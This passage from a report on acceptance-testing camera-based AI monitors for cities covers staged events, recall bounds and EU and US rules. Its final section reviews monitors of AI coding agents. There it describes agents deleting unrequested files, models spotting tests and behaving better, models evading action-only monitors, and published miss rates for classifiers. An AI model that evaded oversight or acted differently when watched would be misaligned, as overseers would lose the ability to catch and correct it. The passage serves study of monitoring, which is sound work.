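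The remaining causes lie mostly outside the model. A more accurate model gives a city a better choice of thresholds, but the city can still choose one that misses too much. The model's alerts don't show which events it missed, and they don't help if nobody reads them. New uses may become a bigger problem as models improve, because software that can answer any question about a video is useful to more people than software that only counts cars.

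### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Troubled systems leave more records than systems that work well, which may leave only invoices even after ten years. The public knows in detail how Baltimore County handled one gun alert because police detained a student over a bag of chips. Utah's auditor examined Banjo after news about its founder's past, and Joel Feder could investigate his own wrongful stop because he was a journalist.

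If failures are more likely to be publicized, the public record can greatly overstate how often systems fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 city systems fail badly, and half of those failures lead to an audit, a lawsuit or a major news story, compared with 2% of the other systems. The public record would then contain 50 failures and 18 other systems. Counting these cases would give a failure rate of 74%, when the real rate is 10%.

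Other selection effects make failures look rarer than they are. Suppliers publicize their successes, and a useless monitor may go unnoticed if it rarely raises an alert. We can't correct the count without knowing how many failures go unnoticed, so the cases are good evidence of how monitors can fail but not of how often they do.

France's trial is less affected, because the law required an evaluation however the trial went. But the Olympics were not a typical setting for a camera system. A summary published by the Sénat found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, although all of the system's users had praised the technology.

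## How to evaluate a monitor before and during use

Before buying a monitor, a city needs to know how many alerts its staff will get, how many will be worth acting on, and how many real events the software will miss. About a month of testing on the city's own cameras gives good figures for the first two, but missed events are much harder to count.

The buyer or an independent tester should run the evaluation. A supplier who knew when staged events were coming could lower the alert threshold for the day, catch nearly all of them, and raise it again before anyone counted false alerts.

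### Define the event and measure what staff already catch

"Person on the track" is a poor definition of an event, because it includes drivers and cleaners. A better one is "a person without permission is on the track or in a closed area, and the supervisor must send someone or stop the trains within a minute." Staff can then judge whether an alert was correct, useful and in time. If they can't name anything they would do about an alert, as with litter at Willesden Green, the city doesn't need it.

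Two people should apply the definition separately to about 50 recorded clips. If they often disagree, they need to rewrite the definition, since any score would depend on who labeled the clips. For some targets, such as San José's lived-in vehicles, people may keep disagreeing however the definition is worded.

The city then records how well staff do without the monitor. For about a month, staff log every event they notice, how they noticed it and how long the response took. The city can also stage a few dozen events without warning the operators. A monitor with 70% recall would greatly help operators who notice 10% of intruders, but would add little for a team that already finds 95%.

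This is also the time to set the pass marks, because once the results are in, it's tempting to lower them to match what the monitor achieved, such as 60% recall.

### Run the monitor in shadow on the real site

The supplier first tunes the zones and thresholds on the city's cameras. The city then freezes the settings and software version and starts the shadow run, with the alerts hidden from control room staff. Footage from the tuning period shouldn't count toward the results, and the city has to measure recall and false alerts with the same settings.

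Four weeks is a sensible minimum, because it covers weekends, night shifts and some bad weather. The city should record the number of alerts on the busiest shift as well as the average, because an average of twelve per shift, which sounds manageable, could include a stormy night with 200.

A shadow run has an ethical problem. If the software detects someone on the tracks and nobody looks at the alert, that person could die. One solution is to have someone outside the control room watch the most serious alerts and phone the staff about any emergency. The tester should mark those cases so they don't count as events the staff found themselves.

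The test also requires the city to keep footage for a few weeks, and San Diego's detectives first became interested in that city's video because it was stored. Only the testers should have access, and the city should set a deletion date before recording starts.

### Stage events and allow for small numbers

If testers stage 60 intrusions and the monitor catches 54, its recall in the test is 90%. With only 60 events, chance could have shifted this figure noticeably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%.

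Even this range assumes that the 60 events are independent. If six people each walk through ten times, the monitor may keep missing the same short person in the same dark coat. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of events per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 60 events give only about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 71% to 97%. Having 60 people walk through once each would be a better test.

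Recall can also vary with conditions. If the monitor caught all 30 daytime intruders but only 24 of 30 at night, its average recall would be 90% even though its night-time recall was 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 90%.

Staged events are often easier to detect than real ones. An actor from the project team tends to walk upright through the middle of the frame, while a real intruder may run, crouch or keep to the shadows. If half of real intruders behave like the actors, and the monitor catches 90% of those but only 50% of the rest, its recall is 90% in staged tests but 70% in real use. Testers can reduce this gap by copying past incidents, choosing routes and clothing at random, and paying some outsiders a bonus if they get past the software.

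### Have independent people label the alerts

Two people who work for neither the supplier nor the project should label each alert as correct or incorrect, and as useful or not. They shouldn't see each other's labels or the monitor's confidence score. A third person should settle disagreements. If there are thousands of alerts, a random sample of several hundred is enough.

A high agreement rate can be misleading when useful alerts are rare. Two labelers who each marked a random 5% of alerts as useful would still agree on about 90% of them, because both would reject nearly all of them. A more informative measure is how often both labelers agree on the alerts that at least one of them called useful.

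### Search for missed events

The obvious way to look for misses is to watch a random sample of clips that raised no alert. But if labelers watch 3,000 such clips and find no events, they haven't established much.

If a fraction q of the unflagged clips contain a missed event, the chance of finding none in n clips is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on q, which is very close to 3/n. If 3,000 clips contain no missed events, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a city whose cameras produce a million unflagged clips a day could still be missing 1,000 events a day.

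| Clips watched, no events found | Upper bound on misses per million clips | Viewing time at 10 seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 83 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 833 hours |

Even 300,000 clips might not be enough. In the example at the start of the report, a monitor correctly reported 9 events in a million clips. If 300,000 clips bound its misses at 10, its recall could still be as low as 9/19, or 47%. With 3,000 clips, the bound is 1,000 misses, and its recall could be below 1%. The labelers will also overlook some events. If they notice only 80%, the bound of 1,000 rises to 1,250.

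Staged events give a much tighter estimate of how many events a monitor misses than a random sample does, for much less work. If tests with staged events put a monitor's recall at 80% to 95%, and it correctly reports 50 real events, it has missed roughly 3 to 13 others. But this estimate holds only if real events are as easy to detect as the staged ones, an assumption that a random sample doesn't need.

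Labelers can search more efficiently by concentrating on clips that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the million unflagged clips fall in this range, and labelers watch 2,000 of them and find 4 events. Each watched clip represents 5 in the group, so they estimate 20 misses, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 50. If they had instead watched 3,000 clips chosen at random from the whole million, they would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of those 20.

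This method works badly for events that the software doesn't recognize. A gun held close to the body may get a score near zero. If the labelers also watch 1,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring clips and find nothing, there could still be almost 3,000 misses among them. They should watch some low-scoring clips anyway, because a single event there would show that the score can't be trusted. The contract has to give the city access to scores below the threshold, because suppliers might not otherwise provide them.

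The tester can also check the monitor against the incident records that staff keep during the shadow run, when they can't see its alerts. If staff logged 40 events and the monitor caught 28 of them, its recall for logged events is 70%. Its recall for all events will be lower if staff and software both notice the easy cases and miss the hard ones. Once the monitor goes live, its alerts will lead staff to log events they would otherwise have missed, so the log will no longer be independent.

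The tester should separately count events that no camera could have shown, as at the Gare de Lyon in Paris.

### Test the people who receive the alerts

Nobody in the control room responds to alerts during a shadow run, so the staff need their own test. The city runs the monitor live on a few cameras and gives operators a seeded test like the one suggested for Baltimore County's reviewers, with real and harmless events mixed in among the ordinary alerts. The city measures how often operators make the right decision, how long they take and whether the message reaches whoever has to act.

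Operators should know that drills happen but not when. Police dispatchers need to know the time of each drill so that they don't send armed officers. Drills should also be fairly rare compared with real alerts, or staff may start to assume that anything serious is a drill.

### Decide when to stop and when to retest

Stopping conditions are easier to agree on before anyone depends on the system. They should include a limit on workload, a minimum recall, and the kinds of incident serious enough that a single one would pause the system, such as police pointing guns at someone after staff canceled an alert. The city should also set a date when the system will end unless it has produced an agreed benefit.

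A small monthly test can detect a large fall in recall. Suppose the city stages 20 events a month and investigates if the monitor misses 5 or more. If recall is still 90%, the city would investigate by chance in about 4% of months. If recall has dropped to 70%, it would investigate in about 76% of months, so it would probably notice the drop within two months.

Any change to the model, a camera or the purpose requires another test, though not always a full one. For a software update, the tester can run saved footage through the old and new versions and review only the clips where their outputs differ. The supplier must not have that footage, because it could use it to train the new version. If a camera is moved, the tester needs to stage new events at that camera. If the purpose changes, the tester needs to repeat the whole procedure, starting with the definition.

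### A worked acceptance test

A transit operator wants to use 50 cameras at a few stations to detect people on the track or in closed areas. It divides the day into three eight-hour shifts and runs the monitor in shadow mode for 28 days, or 84 shifts. The numbers are invented but fairly realistic.

The monitor raises 1,008 alerts. Labelers judge 605 correct, but most of those show drivers and maintenance workers. Only 50 alerts show someone who shouldn't have been there, and each of these is a separate incident. The tester also stages 40 intrusions in each of four conditions, and later runs 20 drills with staff.

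| Measure | Required | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alerts per shift | 20 or fewer | 12 | Yes |
| Alerts in the busiest shift | 40 or fewer | 31 | Yes |
| Staff time per shift, at 90 seconds per alert | 30 minutes or less | 18 minutes | Yes |
| Useful-alert share | at least 3% | 5% | Yes |
| Useful alerts about events staff had not noticed | at least 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Staged events caught, quiet daytime | at least 34 of 40 | 39 | Yes |
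| Staged events caught, crowded daytime | at least 34 of 40 | 34 | Yes |
| Staged events caught, night | at least 34 of 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Staged events caught, heavy rain | at least 34 of 40 | 25 | No |
| Drills with the right decision within a minute | at least 18 of 20 | 18 | Yes |

Precision was 60%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work the alerts create and what the operator gains from it. Reviewing all the alerts would take about 25 hours, or half an hour for each useful one. Staff found 20 of the 50 intruders without the monitor, so the review would take about 50 minutes for each additional intruder. That seems well worth the time for people on railway tracks, but it wouldn't be for litter.

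The log gives a second estimate of recall. Staff noticed 23 intruders in view of the cameras, and the monitor caught 20 of them, or 87%. The monitor caught 50 intruders in all, so if staff and the monitor detect intruders independently, the total was about 50 × 23/20, or 57. Together they found 53. Labelers also watched 3,000 unflagged clips and found no more intruders, but 50 cameras produce about 12 million ten-second clips in 28 days, so this is only weak evidence that the monitor missed few.

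The monitor must pass every workload, usefulness and drill measure, and the operator accepts it only in conditions where it also passes the recall test. It can therefore go live except in heavy rain, when the operator keeps its existing patrols. An operator who checked only the overall recall of 84% would have missed the weakness in heavy rain.

The pass mark of 34 out of 40 puts the lower end of the 95% interval for recall at about 71%. The mark is strict, though, because a monitor with a true recall of 85% in all four conditions would pass all four tests only about 14% of the time, while one with 95% would almost always pass. An operator that would accept 85% should stage more events and lower the mark slightly, so that a good monitor is less likely to fail by chance.

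The supplier can fix the rain problem and try again with new staged events, but the operator should limit the number of attempts. A monitor with a true recall of 75% has a 10% chance of passing a 40-event test in one attempt and a 26% chance of passing at least once in three.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require parts of this procedure, but only for "high-risk" systems. The rules for a list of sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment signed on July 8, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in certain regulated products will now apply from August 2, 2028.

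Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. But high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they haven't changed.

Many city monitors may not be high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the part on sensitive uses, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), explains that the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but surveillance of public places isn't an area of its own. Software that only reports abandoned bags or dense crowds would be high-risk only if its purpose matched a listed use. Under the draft, a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a person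 check the output.

For systems that do count, the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires suppliers to test them before selling them, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose. This is close to setting pass marks in advance. But the supplier does the testing, and the article allows but does not require testing in real-world conditions. Article 15, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

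The Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that this can't be a purely technical question, because someone has to choose the metrics, balance them against each other, pick the test data and set the acceptance threshold, and each choice favors some errors over others. Their example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that classified everyone as healthy could score about the same. A gun detector that never raised an alert would score even higher, because guns appear even more rarely in camera footage.

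The technical standards meant to fill in the details are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to suppliers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organization using the system also has duties. It must assign competent, trained people to oversee the system. It must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. The article doesn't require an acceptance test at the site or mention looking for missed events. A log of alerts wouldn't be enough to find those without the footage.

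### NIST's guidance and public buying rules

In the United States, NIST has described the problem of monitoring AI after installation but hasn't yet prescribed a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It focuses on generative AI, but many of its findings also apply to cameras.

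They write that tests before release are mostly done in controlled settings, which can't account for real-world conditions. Participants wanted standards for how to monitor systems in use and said it was often unclear what to measure. Some also mentioned the "streetlight effect," the tendency to look where data are easy to get, as cities do when they count alerts but not misses.

Public buying rules are more practical but leave gaps. Utah's recommended principles and questions, written after the Banjo affair, cover several of the steps that the AI Act leaves out:

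| Step | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Utah's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Set measures of success in advance | Supplier must | Supplier should, in its bid |
| Measure performance without the system | No explicit requirement | Buyer should ask about the current method |
| Test at the buyer's site | Optional | Not required |
| Disclose errors | Supplier must state accuracy and metrics | Buyer should ask about false positives and negatives |
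| Search for missed events | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
| Monitor results after installation | Supplier and user must | Project should include automatic reporting |
| Stop using a failing system | User must suspend it if it presents a risk | Buyer should decide how to recognize failure |

A useful contract template would add the missing steps as buyer's rights, including the right to stage events without notice, see scores below the threshold, hear about model updates before installation, and leave without penalty if the system fails. TfL's contract with Bosch already lets TfL leave after the shadow phase. Contracts also need to define accuracy so that false alerts count against the supplier, which New York's gunshot detection contract did not do.

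The Commission could improve the European rules through the guidance and voluntary template for suppliers' monitoring plans that it must publish by September 2, 2027. If the template included regular staged events and an estimate of misses, suppliers would have a reason to build tools for both.

### Cost and delay

The worked test is not very expensive. These are rough estimates of the staff time:

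| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write the definition and pass marks | 30 |
| Measure performance without the monitor | 60 |
| Supervise the shadow run | 20 |
| Stage 160 events | 80 |
| Label 1,008 alerts twice | 34 |
| Search for misses and check the log | 27 |
| Run 20 drills | 20 |
| Analyze and report | 40 |
| Total | 311 |

At $60 an hour, that costs just under $19,000. Even ten times as much, for a larger network, would be about 7% of the $2.6 million Baltimore County is paying over three years for gun detection.

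Delay is the more serious objection. In the worked test, 30 intruders whom nobody noticed during the shadow run might have been stopped if the monitor had been live. Meeting formal requirements can also take much longer than the tests. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of waiting months for approval of studies that were supposed to be exempt from full review. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed this problem instead of fixing it.

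She may be right that the Act requires too much paperwork, but a law can do that and still not require the most informative tests. People could follow all the Act's rules on risk management, documentation and logs without ever walking past a camera to see whether it raises an alert.

Cities can also shorten the delay by using the month before installation to measure how staff do without the monitor, and by going live on each group of cameras as soon as it passes its tests. If they choose at random which stations go first, they can compare injuries or response times there with those at stations still waiting. One careful study of a product, like the National Physical Laboratory's test of face recognition, can save many buyers from repeating every test. They then need to check only their own cameras, alert volumes and staff.

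The amount of testing should depend on the harm an error can do. A pothole detector needs only a few days of checking, while software whose alerts can send armed police to a school should go through every step before its first live alert. A shadow run at a school will probably include no guns, so recall can only be measured with staged events, and a district that skips them won't know whether the system detects guns.

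## Which lessons apply to AI that monitors other AI systems

AI companies monitor their own systems with classifiers or language models that read what a system receives, does or writes, and flag anything suspicious. These monitors may flag misuse, such as a user asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. They may also flag misbehavior by the system itself, such as an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) deleting files nobody asked it to delete.

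Many monitors read an agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

OpenAI combines several monitors for its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. Queensland's traffic cameras also have several stages of review.

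### Error rates for a monitor of coding agents

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a monitor in everyday use. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode," a classifier decides instead. A fast filter that errs toward blocking checks the riskier types of action, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results from early 2026:

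| Test data | Cases | Error measured | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage has much the same effect as a higher threshold. It removes about 95% of the false blocks, but more than doubles the share of real dangerous actions that get through.

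The full system missed real cases three times as often as synthetic ones. With 52 real cases, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, which is above the 5.7% for synthetic cases. But the two sets contain different kinds of behavior, so the gap doesn't show how much easier synthetic cases are in general. The real cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They exclude actions that nobody noticed, which the monitor may be worse at catching.

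### Rare events and cheap false alerts

The base-rate problem also applies to AI that monitors other AI systems. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, a monitor with these error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the actions it blocked would be dangerous.

That would be far too many alerts for people to review, but auto mode doesn't send each one to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission, so a false alert often results in only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

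A monitor that sends its alerts to staff has to be more selective. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day and at most one per 10,000 sessions. Many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, so there were fewer real problems than alerts.

No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming. This is good news if the monitor would have caught such behavior, but the lack of alerts alone can't show that it would. Willesden Green's weapon detector had the same problem.

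### Whether the user gave permission

At Willesden Green, the software could detect a person in a closed area but could not determine whether that person was allowed to be there. Anthropic's classifier has a similar weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request can leave unclear what the user has agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) may want it to delete only the copies on her own computer, or the shared copies as well.

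The classifier has an advantage over a camera because it can read the user's request. But the request may be ambiguous, and two people labeling the case might disagree about what it allowed.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test that used many such requests, varying how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones, compared with Anthropic's figures of 17% and 0.4%.

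The stress test doesn't show that Anthropic's figures are wrong. Its scenarios covered only four types of task, 56% of the agent's actions counted as dangerous, and another language model did most of the labeling. The test's results also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some routine types of action without checking them. A better classifier would not have caught those 51, just as better software would not have detected the crowding at the Gare de Lyon.

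### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Human reviewers may be an even weaker safeguard for AI agents than they were in city control rooms. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran a seeded test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

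The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the gap is so large that these objections probably don't change the conclusion. City control rooms could run the same kind of test, staging events both early and late in a shift.

The results also show how little a second reviewer can add. People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

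People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't show that they judge them well.

### Searching complete logs for misses

Missed events are easier to look for in an AI company's records than in a city's. A street camera records only what happens in its view, while an AI system's log can contain every request, command and result. A tester can replay the log through a new version of the monitor or try a different threshold, and an investigator can trace how an incident began.

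A second language model can read far more of the log than people could. But if it resembles the monitor, it may overlook the same cases, so people still need to read a random sample. Privacy also limits which sessions can be searched. Anthropic's study of real sessions included only accounts whose users had agreed to let it use their data, and those users may not be typical.

Someone has to search even a complete log to find what the monitor missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it covers only the cases that somebody noticed, as did the SNCF's comparison of alerts with incident reports in France. AISI built a monitor to detect AI models cheating in tests and checked it against examples that people had found, but rightly still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

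### Staged cases that may not resemble real ones

A tester can generate thousands of records of an agent misbehaving much faster than they could stage intrusions at a railway station, and without sending anyone onto the tracks. The sample can therefore be large enough to measure recall precisely, at least for the staged cases.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test auto mode. It kept one set of attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them, then used that set to check the improved classifier. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

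The choice of staged cases can matter more than their number. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how testers generated the cases. It also reports that nobody has solved how to show that such cases resemble real ones.

Limited use under close monitoring can reveal behavior that testers didn't anticipate. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use in 2026, staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

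### When the watched system recognizes a test

People sometimes change their behavior because of a monitor, as some New York drivers may have done when bus cameras caught vehicles blocking bus stops. But an intruder at a station usually can't tell whether the operator is running a test that day, while an AI model might recognize a test from details of the task. If the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, it will look safer than it is, and testers will see too little of the behavior the monitor is supposed to catch.

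In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), which presents evidence that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. It reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. Newer models can generally solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what they write. In simulated tests, they also more often avoided detection by a monitor that saw only their actions.

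*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some models' written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported that their newer models are harder to monitor. But AISI measured control over written reasoning by telling models what to leave out, and it has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

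In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called reading a model's reasoning a promising but imperfect safeguard that might be fragile. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over their written reasoning, which was reassuring for anyone relying on it.

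OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, helps explain the change. They studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. Models got better at solving problems without written steps as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes in model design also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what their written steps contain.

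Wang and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They call the two abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can leave something out of its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at working without written reasoning.

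Some monitors work without the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it can still block a dangerous action if the reasoning leaves out the motive. But a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch harmful intent behind actions that look harmless. A company therefore has good reason to use both and to measure how many cases each catches that the other misses.

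A company also needs to retest its monitor whenever it replaces the model being watched, even if the monitor hasn't changed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for a monitor to catch harm by reading a model's reasoning, and proposes a separate indicator for each. These indicators could make a decline in the monitor's performance easier to trace, because when several get worse at once, the earliest failed condition shows where the problem began.

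### What the city cases can't supply

The city cases provide no error rates for monitors of AI systems. The Met's rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces is specific to particular software, cameras and watchlists, so it can't be used to estimate how often a language model will wrongly flag an agent's command. Even for auto mode alone, the miss rate ranged from 6% to 81% depending on the test cases and the version. The city cases also don't show how common misbehavior by AI agents is, which largely determines how many alerts will be correct.

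Some causes of failure don't carry over either. Rain and badly placed cameras have no close equivalent in a text log. AI monitors also face a problem that the city monitors didn't, because the owner of an AI system can replace it with a more capable version overnight. The cases are more useful as a list of mistakes to check for, such as counting alerts without searching for missed events or assuming that reviewers will notice a rare event.

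Auditors in Chicago and New York could compare gunshot alerts with police records that the supplier didn't control. AI companies mostly lack this kind of independent check. Anthropic and OpenAI build both the monitors and the models being monitored, and they supplied most of the field figures given here. An outside auditor would need access to a random sample of their logs, including sessions that raised no alert.
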